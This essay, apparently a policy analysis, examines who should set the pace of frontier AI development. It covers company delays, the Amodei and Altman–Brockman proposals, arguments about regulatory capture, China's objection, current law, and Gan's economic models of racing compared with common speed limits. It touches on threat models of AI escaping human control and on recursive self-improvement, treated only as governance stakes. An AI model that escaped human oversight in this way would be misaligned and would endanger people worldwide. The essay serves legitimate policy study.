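But the essay contained little financial news. Readers of the prospectus had known since 26 October that Anthropic was delaying pre-training by more than a month. On the day of the essay, the index provider MSCI also added the shares to its global indexes, which obliged funds that track them to buy. The shares had already been recovering. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, and had risen 24 percent, to about $92, by the last close before the essay. That rise was bigger than the one on the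 day of the essay. At most, the price suggests that investors didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

The revenue figures don't show what waiting cost Anthropic either. Its revenue grew fastest in the second quarter, while it was holding Mythos back, and growth fell to 47 percent in the third, so both defenders and critics of caution could cite the figures. Zvi offers explanations for the slower quarter that don't depend on how long Anthropic waited to release anything: customers disliked several of the Opus models, Astra was impressive, and some people think demand always dips in summer.

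Comparing companies doesn't show what slowing down costs either. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused in 2026 and apparently kept growing, but the market was expanding so fast that they could have grown despite a considerable loss. Google kept releasing models through the autumn, but its advertising business would keep it rich even if that was unwise. The delay to pre-training is also too recent to have cost any sales, because the delayed model would not have reached customers for some time.

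Caution could also be profitable for the industry as a whole but not for the company that practises it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious accident involving any developer's frontier AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that affect all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful developer that prevents an accident of its own also protects the revenue of its rivals, who contribute nothing to the cost. It can still lose its customers' trust because of an accident at a less careful company.

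## Who has the right to set the pace?

An AI system that escaped human control would also harm people who own no shares in any AI company, use none of its products and have no vote in the country where it is based. Whoever sets the pace of development imposes a risk on these people, and being able to build the system doesn't give a company the right to impose it.

### Consent, fair procedure and good results

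A decision-maker can claim the right to decide on three grounds. The people affected may have consented, either directly or through a government they can vote out. The decision may come from a fair procedure, with public rules, an impartial judge and a chance to object. Or the decision-maker may get good results. A decision can easily meet one of these grounds and fail another. A doctor who secretly gives a patient the right drug gets a good result without consent, and voters can approve a reckless plan in a fair referendum.

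Eight billion people will never agree on one pace, so consent can't require unanimity. Slowing down also affects people who weren't asked. If Bostrom is right about the lives that superintelligence could save, a dying patient has as much reason to complain about a delay as a healthy child has to complain about a sprint. The most anyone can ask for is a decision-maker whom the affected people can influence and replace. Even that offers little protection against extinction, because nobody would be left to replace the decision-maker, so people need to consent to irreversible risks before those risks are taken.

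Good results are a weak basis for a decision that nobody has made before. People can judge a central bank by past inflation, but no developer has a record of building superintelligence safely. People also disagree about which results count as good. Someone who cares mainly about curing disease and someone who cares mainly about human survival could accept the same forecast and still want different speeds.

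### What each posture can claim

A sprinting company has the consent of its investors and customers, but not of bystanders. Its best defence is that an elected government permits the sprint. President Trump rejects a slowdown because China would catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a news feature that shares its title with the employees' statement. American voters chose him, which gives an American sprint some democratic backing at home but none in Brazil or Nigeria, where a loss of control would be just as deadly.

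A company that judges its own safety case has a large financial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's rules add a check for when the company goes ahead partly because its model would add little to the danger that other developers already create. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, must both approve that reasoning, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But both are part of the company's own governance. GovAI also points out that the company can use its risk reports to signal that the industry's total risk is unacceptably high while still deciding to proceed. That is admirably frank, but the company would be telling the people exposed to the risk that it was unacceptable while adding to it.

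Amodei's argument for trusting careful developers depends on their results. His November essay argues that developers and governments largely determine how dangerous AI turns out to be, and that good choices can make the risks very small. Zvi calls this a theory of operational excellence, and complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how it would find out in time that it couldn't. Without that explanation, outsiders are being asked to take Amodei's word that Anthropic can do it.

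An open coalition has a better claim to fair procedure, because its members can check one another. But they may not represent anyone else. If they are companies, they could agree on a pace that suits their profits, which competition law exists partly to prevent. If they are governments, whom they represent depends on which governments join. Under Plan A, the United States and China would set the ceiling, and only about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries. Chinese citizens can't vote their government out, so the share of people with any real say would be even smaller.

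A domestic speed limit would have a narrower mandate than an international one but is more practical. The AI Futures Project thinks it may be a good place to start. A law passed by Congress would have the consent of at least one electorate and could apply to most of the leading developers.

### What the employees asked for

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that pacing the whole frontier would require. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They want society to have the option of buying time, but they leave open who would decide to use it.

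The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. Competitors rarely sign the same request, and these people know the technology better than almost anyone. But they are unrepresentative of the public because they chose to work in AI and are paid to advance it, and many probably own shares in their employers. The statement is good evidence that insiders doubt the industry can control its own pace, but not of what the public would accept.

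Some added comments in a personal capacity. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. That would be faster, but it would let the companies write the first draft of the rules. Christian Ryan of Anthropic writes that, as a foreign national, he considers a US-backed effort existential for the free world. He is asking a government he can't vote for to provide protection, and most people in the world can't vote for it either.

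### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay went further than the employees' statement by arguing that developers should actually slow down. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. His plan had three steps: companies would let in embedded evaluators; democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace together; and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

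Berkowitz reported that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay or its direction within nine hours. The second step would have companies jointly govern the limit on their own speed. Regulators need the companies' knowledge, but nobody would let banks vote on how much capital they must hold.

The November essay gives government a clearer role. Amodei names five principles for legislation, including a speed limit meant to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without any human taking part. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the essay on each of them, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the terms of the last two most clearly:

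1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block releases, internal use and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk.
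3. Every frontier company would give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Once models reached set levels of capability, the authorities could block the training or deployment of any that lacked matching safety and security.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) notes that the evaluators' role is modelled on that of bank supervisors. A bank supervisor works for a public authority and can give orders, whereas embedded evaluators currently work inside AI companies at the companies' invitation. Zvi adds that the companies have given less access than they promised, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

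Suppose AI becomes so good at research that each model could design and train its successor in a day. A waiting period of 90 days would still limit the company to about four generations a year, and one of 60 days to about six. Anthropic's own trial period of 14 days would allow about 24. The wait would therefore prevent the most extreme acceleration, but it wouldn't limit how much better each generation can be. A company could also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count as "significantly" more capable, so whoever defined "significantly" would control much of the pace.

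Amodei does not claim that his company should set the pace. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk. He also wants a well-defined administrative process, so that officials can't block a model through secret or arbitrary decisions. Such a process would give developers public rules and a chance to respond, both of which fair procedure requires.

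### Altman and Brockman's limit

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for common standards. The first, and more unusual, is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second, which resembles a safety case, is that developers should have to prove their safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

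This limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control even a well-meaning system if it is vastly beyond their understanding. A developer with an excellent safety case could therefore still have to stop, because the decision would depend on both whether the system was dangerous and whether people wanted to share the world with something so much cleverer than they are. The limit could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

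That question is about values, so technical experts have no special authority to settle it. Altman seems to agree. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. But neither he nor the joint proposal explains how society would decide, and the proposal doesn't specify a numerical limit or who would enforce it. The decision could be made through a vote in Congress, a treaty or a committee of companies, and these would give very different people a say.

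It does name perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a yardstick. Perplexity can roughly rank models against one another, but it is a poor measure of how far a model has surpassed people, because nobody judges a person's intelligence by how well they guess the next word. Some other measure would have to connect perplexity to human ability. If the companies choose that measure, they will have decided much of the question before society gets to answer it.

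OpenAI has its own reason to want a shared standard. Altman and Brockman write that their September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. A common limit would solve both problems. This is the logic of a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating, provided the others do too. OpenAI would have reason to want such a limit whether it cared only about the public or only about itself, which is why critics look hard at its motives.

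### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends to its own advantage the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, made the accusation on the day of Amodei's first essay. Berkowitz reported that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier development voluntarily. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

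Both companies have since slowed some of their work, including Anthropic's delay of its next model, so they deserve some credit by Sacks's own test. The test isn't very good, though, because a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to stop alone, just as someone can vote for higher taxes without donating to the government. A company could also accept a short delay to win rules that protect it for years.

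A better test is to ask who would gain from each rule. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let established companies keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reported. If complying cost every company $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

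Most start-ups would never have to pay for compliance, because Amodei's rules apply only near the frontier. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, already limits its main duties to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The companies most at risk are those trying to join the leaders. A new developer that can afford a $500 million training run could probably find another $20 million for compliance. Waiting for a regulator would be harder, because a start-up with nine months' money could run out, while Google has advertising revenue to live on.

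The speed limit would hurt newcomers less than a licensing system would. It relieves the leading companies of the pressure to outrun one another, but it also gives the companies behind them time to catch up. Testing and approval make catching up harder if they are slow or expensive. The second principle is therefore a greater concern than the fourth for anyone worried about newcomers being shut out.

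Companies can also gain an advantage by writing the first draft of regulation. In June 2026 OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, most commentators asked why OpenAI had written it. The institute examined what would make the framework work, and found that OpenAI's list of obligations is a sequence in which later steps depend on earlier ones that the framework doesn't mention. A government with few experts could easily adopt such a list without noticing the missing steps. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that there has to be AI expertise "that is not owned by AI companies".

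Anthropic's own detailed proposal would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. This would protect against capture, since a company has much less influence over an evaluator it didn't choose.

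Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying instead. He agrees with much of the November essay. But he says the only federal bill the company has supported was an October industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and made it harder for the government to block dangerous models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him predicting that the company will continue to oppose strong legislation. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

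That would be a good test, and much better than parsing essays. But Bullock goes too far when he says everything about Anthropic's past lobbying fits a company that wants as little democratic oversight as possible. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 while saying it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. A company gives up less by endorsing a law that requires disclosure than by supporting one that could stop a training run, but the endorsement is still support for oversight.

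Le Pogam also objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the power to stop it. Even if no company captures the regulators, an administration could use that power to punish a company it disliked. Published criteria and a right to appeal would reduce the danger, but they would also slow decisions, which is a serious drawback if a model is already misbehaving.

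### The objection from Beijing

The Chinese government rejected the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

The accusation is partly fair. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. In November he asked for strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and for measures to keep China out of data centres abroad. To Beijing, this looks like a plan in which the United States slows down only as far as its lead allows and China has to stay second. The Chinese public would share the danger from American models but have no say in the pace.

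A warning that AI is moving too fast can be true even if acting on it would serve American interests. China's government also has an interest in calling the warning propaganda, because its own developers are trying to catch up.

A more awkward problem for Amodei's plan is that the year or two he wanted in September is longer than the democracies' lead over China, which he put in November at rarely more than six to 12 months. He accepts that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. To get a year or two, the United States would need export controls that slow China down too, or an agreement with Beijing. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in the ability to push the frontier forward, which would allow a longer slowdown. But if China's cooperation is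 necessary, it matters a good deal that Amodei describes China mainly as a threat.

### Those who want a ban

Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI says the proposed waiting periods are too short and nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic above partly supports him, since four large jumps a year would be dramatic. But his criticism applies less to the fifth principle, which would let the authorities block a model's training entirely. How much that power would slow progress depends on where they set the thresholds, and Amodei gives no figures.

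Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that any regulator could use such powers well. Nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a future model will be, so they expect case-by-case approval to let companies continue as before "with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams. They also call this regulatory capture, though Sacks is worried about companies using the rules to keep others out. An agency could fail in both ways, by turning away newcomers and approving everything the leaders submit.

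Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to set the pace. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. A vote in Congress would give this limit far stronger public consent than any company's standard has. But the ban would bind only developers within reach of American law, and a permanent ban passed in 2027 would also bind people who might later have good evidence that superintelligence could be safe.

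Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi asks him to separate the two claims by saying whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country. His answer would matter for legitimacy. If he objects only because others would continue, his disagreement with supporters of a ban is about diplomacy. If he would object even to a universal pause, he thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risk, which is the judgement that people outside the companies have the strongest claim to make for themselves.

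### What the law already requires

Binding law gives the public some information about the pace but very little control over it. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York both require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which describe the capabilities and risks of particular models. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer that published these documents on time could still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

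The documents can also be less revealing than lawmakers hoped. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another that they actually use.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. The Act could delay a release in Europe, but it would do little to stop a company from training the model in Texas and using it there to build the next one.

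Regulators can't judge whether a company is moving too fast if they don't hear about incidents, and even the reporting duty has gaps. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be partly responsible, because the scope of the duty depends on one definition.

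Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability would help people harmed by a moderate accident, but it can't do much about a catastrophe that kills the claimants or bankrupts the company. It therefore gives developers too little reason to slow down for the worst risks.

### What voters might change

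The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said AI regulation would be a top priority.

It is hard to tell from that result how fast voters want AI to develop. They chose between candidates who differed on many other things, and people dislike AI for different reasons. Someone worried about electricity bills may want fewer data centres, and someone worried about unemployment may want help for workers. Neither necessarily has a view on recursive self-improvement. Pollsters could separate these concerns, but only if they told respondents that a slower pace might delay medicines or narrow the lead over China, as well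 as what it might prevent. They would also have to ask whom respondents trust to set the limit, since people who want AI to slow down may not want Anthropic, Congress or the president to do it.

Congress could at least hold that argument in public. Cohen expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and Trump to veto their bills, while Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Unless Congress can muster that or Trump changes his mind, the companies will largely continue to set the American pace, though several of their leaders say they should not set it alone.

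## How do the three postures compare in one model?

As long as companies set the pace, it matters how much faster they go than they would under a rule that bound them all. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the difference by using the same equations to model a race, a common speed limit, one company's restraint and full publication. The inputs are illustrative judgements, several of them from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40 percent under a regime of safety cases. The results therefore show how far apart the postures would be if those judgements were roughly right, and are not forecasts. Gan had Anthropic's Claude derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output, so an independent replication would be useful.

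### Chips, safety knowledge and a prize

In the model, three equally matched companies race from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top human experts. Gan calls this interval the takeoff period. Each company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed throughout the takeoff, and uses the rest to serve customers.

A company that cuts its research share loses less time than one might expect. Research speed rises only with the square root of the chips used. Each company's stock of chips also doubles every six months, so a slow company has more of them by the time it reaches the later stages. With a research share of x, the takeoff lasts T months, where

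2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x)

A share of 50 percent gives 18 months, and halving it to 25 percent adds only about four.

One more month of delay adds safety knowledge, which lowers the cumulative hazard, and exposure, which raises it. Gan calls the net reduction the value of a month, or V. At a research share of 50 percent, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, so V is 0.083, or 8.3 percent, after rounding. V shrinks as companies slow down, because the knowledge they have already gained leaves less hazard to remove.

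Companies have a reason to hurry because finishing earlier improves their odds of winning a commercial prize that only one of them can get. Every company that survives has a business, and the winner also gets the prize, which is worth three times as much as that business. A company that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three finish together. A catastrophe at any company leaves all of them with nothing.

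### What a month of delay has to buy

Suppose the three companies are level, and one of them considers finishing a month later. It would lose in two ways:

- Its earnings arrive a month later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, this costs 0.25 percent of their value. Call this r.
- Its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which takes 5 percent off the expected prize. The prize makes up half of what the company expects to earn, so the loss is 2.5 percent of the total.

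In general, the second loss is κ(N − 1)π / N, where N is the number of companies, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the companies could earn together (0.5).

In return, the company gets a safer industry, but only slightly safer, because its rivals' systems are as dangerous as before. Its own delay lowers the industry's hazard by V/N. Waiting is worthwhile if

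V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π / N

and multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that the value of a month must clear:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

Under a common rule, all three companies wait together. They get the full reduction in hazard, and nobody's chance of the prize changes, so the only cost left is discounting:

V ≥ r = 0.25% a month

A racing company therefore turns down any month of delay that would lower the hazard by less than 8.3 percent. Companies under a common rule would accept a month that lowered it by about 0.25 percent.

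Bostrom's argument for speed, which counts the people who would die waiting for better medicine, leads to nearly the same hurdle as the discount rate. In his basic model, 0.21 percent of people die during each month of waiting. Someone who cared only about saving people now alive would accept any month of delay that lowered the hazard by more than that. Adding the death rate to the discount rate gives a hurdle of 0.46 percent, still far below 8.3 percent.

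### A race and a common rule

Companies slow down until the value of a month falls to their hurdle, which leads to very different speeds.

| Arrangement | Share of chips in capability research | Months to the end of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
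| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The figures for three racing companies are inputs, because Gan chose κ so that the companies would put exactly half of their chips into research. The model is therefore no evidence that real companies race this hard. It does show how far that race is from a common rule, but the difference depends on κ, which nobody has measured. If a head start mattered half as much, racing companies would put 8 percent of their chips into research and run a 49 percent risk. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows.

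A research share of 0.06 percent nearly stops research at first. But if a company's chips double every six months, they multiply about 2,900 times in 69 months, and by the end 0.06 percent of them is more than the company owned in total at the start. Gan takes this growth as given, though companies that could hardly use new chips for research might buy far fewer.

The 12-month limit represents a foreign rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A common rule lowers the risk by 28 points with this limit and by 69 points without it. On these numbers, a domestic speed limit would bring less than half the benefit unless other countries joined.

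More competitors make the race faster, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes less of the shared danger into account. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although Gan gives each new company its own chips instead of dividing a fixed pool. The figures in the table assume that a fourth company makes the others hurry but adds no danger of its own. When Gan gives every company's systems a fixed hazard, companies can respond to more competitors by slowing down, but the total risk still rises with each added company, up to five.

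### More safety work without a speed limit

A company that wants to keep sprinting can offer to spend more on safety. Gan tests this by raising every company's safety share while leaving each company free to choose its speed.

| Share of chips in safety research | Research share when companies race | Risk when they race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
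| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Spending five times as much on safety lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, but the companies use part of their extra safety to go faster. If they had stayed at 50 percent research, the same formulas would put the risk at about 46 percent instead of 54. Companies also go faster when safety research becomes more productive, and in Gan's examples, racing companies lose between 26 and 34 percent of the gain that way.

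Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, even if it becomes law, because each company would still choose its own speed. The Accord's audits could still lower the risk by getting companies to do more safety work, but the model doesn't measure how well they would do that.

A larger safety budget is a weak version of the safety-case posture, because no result can stop the company. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* comes closer to that posture. It studies a single regulated company that must keep its hazard below about 1 percent a month and reach each stage no more than 12 months late.

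Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from the last model in the takeoff would be about 57 times this ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If the company put every chip into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together about 17. The company has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the time limit.

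If safety research is productive enough, the company can do very well by learning first. It puts every chip into safety research for some months, then follows the full-speed path after that delay. Its stock of chips keeps growing, so after a year it can match the old research speed with an eighth of its chips instead of half and keep the rest on safety. The risk comes out at 8 percent even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan.

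The common rule with the same 12-month limit left a risk of 47 percent. The main difference is that chips taken from capability research serve customers under the common rule but go to safety research under the learning-first plan. How a developer uses a delay can therefore matter more than its length. But under the learning-first plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service, including the equivalent of everything they would have received in the first two years. No company could sustain that loss while its rivals kept selling. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with 7.5 months of learning reduces the loss to 4.1 percent over five years.

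### When one company slows down alone

Gan next holds one company to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company slows down | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One company that nearly stops research achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound everyone. Most of that comes from making its own systems safer. If its rivals didn't react, the risk would fall to about 61 percent. Their reaction lowers it by another four points.

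That response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals could speed up instead. When one competitor slows down, a rival is more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But it may also gain more from each extra month of speed, because the remaining contest is closer. With three companies, a small step back by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a company's basic business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan set the prize at exactly three times, so the model is a poor guide to how real rivals would react to modest restraint.

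In the model, if one racing company finished six weeks later, the industry's risk would fall only from 75 to about 74 percent. Anthropic's six-week delay may have reduced risk more, since the company meant to use the time for extra safety work, and the model holds the amount of safety work fixed. But a company that wants to slow the industry with such a short delay has to hope that others copy it.

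### Publishing everything at once

If every company publishes each capability finding immediately, all three work from one shared frontier. They then choose an average research share of 0.06 percent even without a speed limit, the same as under a common rule, and the risk is again 6 percent.

Publication removes both reasons to hurry. A company that does more research speeds up its rivals along with itself, so it doesn't improve its chance of winning the prize. It also can't gain time for itself while the others bear most of the danger, because its research changes everyone's arrival and danger together. Each company therefore weighs the industry's full hazard against ordinary discounting, as it would under a common rule.

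This supports the AI Futures Project's claim that companies have less reason to search for better algorithms if they must share them at once. But Gan lists three ways in which real openness falls short of the ideal:

- If companies publish late, the discoverer keeps a head start for as long as the delay lasts.
- If they keep some research private, they have a reason to race on that part.
- Foreign rivals can read what they publish and use it to catch up.

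Unequal computing power is another problem. Gan gives the three companies equal stocks of chips and treats their published findings as one frontier. In practice, a company with twice as many chips could turn the same published method into a finished model sooner, so some competition would remain even with perfect openness. Plan A combines publication with a ceiling on capability, and Gan's three qualifications suggest that it needs the ceiling.

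### Is the prize or the shared danger to blame?

In the model, companies race partly to win the prize and partly because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. Gan removes these causes one at a time.

If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. The effect is smaller if companies first count all the danger from their own research while still competing for the prize. That change lowers the risk to 33 percent, so ending speed's effect on who wins closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending that effect closes 65 percent of the gap.

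The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of its danger will give up a private advantage, such as a better chance of the prize, only if doing so reduces the hazard three times as much as it would need to if the company counted all of it. The 91 percent is therefore easy to misread, and policymakers would learn more from the effect of each remedy alone. Perfect liability, which would make each company pay for all the danger it added, would leave a risk of 33 percent. Removing all benefit from arriving first would leave 12 percent, but the only practical ways anyone has proposed to do that are sharing the findings or sharing the prize.

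### How far the results survive other inputs

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is at the high end of the estimates Gan considers, so the model also runs with 25 percent. A racing company's hurdle then falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. A common rule allows a research share of 0.72 percent, which means a takeoff of about 48 months. This lowers the risk from 25 to 4 percent. The rule is still well worth having, but it removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The prize also explains less of the race. Removing it first closes 69 percent of the gap and removing it second closes 20 percent, for an average of 44 percent.

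Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. Gan notes that the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff and the surveys don't. Still, if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, Gan can no longer use the prize to explain a 50 percent research share, because discounting and the shared danger would be enough to push companies past that share.

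Gan doesn't report what a common rule would do if the danger were 5 percent, but the paper's figures imply that companies would cut their research share only to about a quarter. The takeoff would last 22 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 5 to about 4 percent. People who accept every equation in the model can therefore still disagree about whether the industry should wait four months or four years, depending on whether they put the danger at 5 or 75 percent.

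A faster takeoff makes the race worse. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of a takeoff range from 9 to 18 months, so Gan's baseline is at the slow end. If the same 75 percent danger is compressed into 9 or 12 months, each month at a dangerous stage adds more hazard, and companies have more reason to get through that stage quickly. With κ unchanged, companies put 95 percent of their chips into research, finish in seven to nine months, and run a risk of 77 to 79 percent. A common rule would still stretch the takeoff past five years and lower the risk to 8 to 10 percent. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, companies race less hard and run a 66 percent risk, compared with 4 percent under a common rule.

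The results change most if safety research is less productive than assumed. At three quarters of the assumed productivity, racing companies go as fast as they can and run an 89 percent risk, while a common rule reduces it to 7 percent. At half, Gan finds no stable race in which all three companies choose the same speed. At zero, as the first section explained, nobody has any reason to slow down. A common rule therefore keeps its advantage even if safety research is a fair amount less productive than assumed, but loses it at some lower level that Gan doesn't report.

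### Customers, consent and foreign rivals

In the model, the racing companies earn nothing from customers until the takeoff ends. A common rule moves nearly half of each company's chips from research to customers, which earns nothing in the model but could in reality be worth a great deal at first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing power to serve customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, although it couldn't meet all the demand. Slowing down might therefore cost companies less than Gan's hurdle implies. But the extra chips would earn less as the AI models aged, because companies would be selling nearly the same product for 69 months.

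*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies one regulated company that can take chips for extra safety work from either its customers or its capability research. Taking them from customers, mostly early in the takeoff, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service at the takeoff's average level. But once capability research uses more than 64 percent of a company's chips, slowing research becomes the smaller sacrifice. Gan assumes that serving customers takes 45 percent of computing, whereas serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing costs. Anthropic's accounts therefore suggest that it is past the 64 percent point, although the remaining 73 percent also includes free users and the company's own use of Claude.

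The model leaves out legitimacy. Its common rule is in economic terms a cartel, which maximises the joint earnings of three companies and counts a catastrophe only as the loss of their businesses. The rule makes everyone safer, but only as a side effect. A government that also counted the people who would die would accept a month of delay for an even smaller reduction in hazard. The model also doesn't show whether voters would tolerate a takeoff of nearly six years or trust the companies that agreed to it.

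Whether anyone could keep to a slow pace depends most on foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds to its model a country that starts six months behind and doesn't choose to slow down. This follower gets 81 percent of its early progress from the leader's discoveries, so its progress slows as it closes the gap, and it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With this rival in the model, some domestic rules backfire. A monthly risk ceiling, for example, makes the leader's systems safer but raises the risk for the world, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can draw level at a dangerously high capability.

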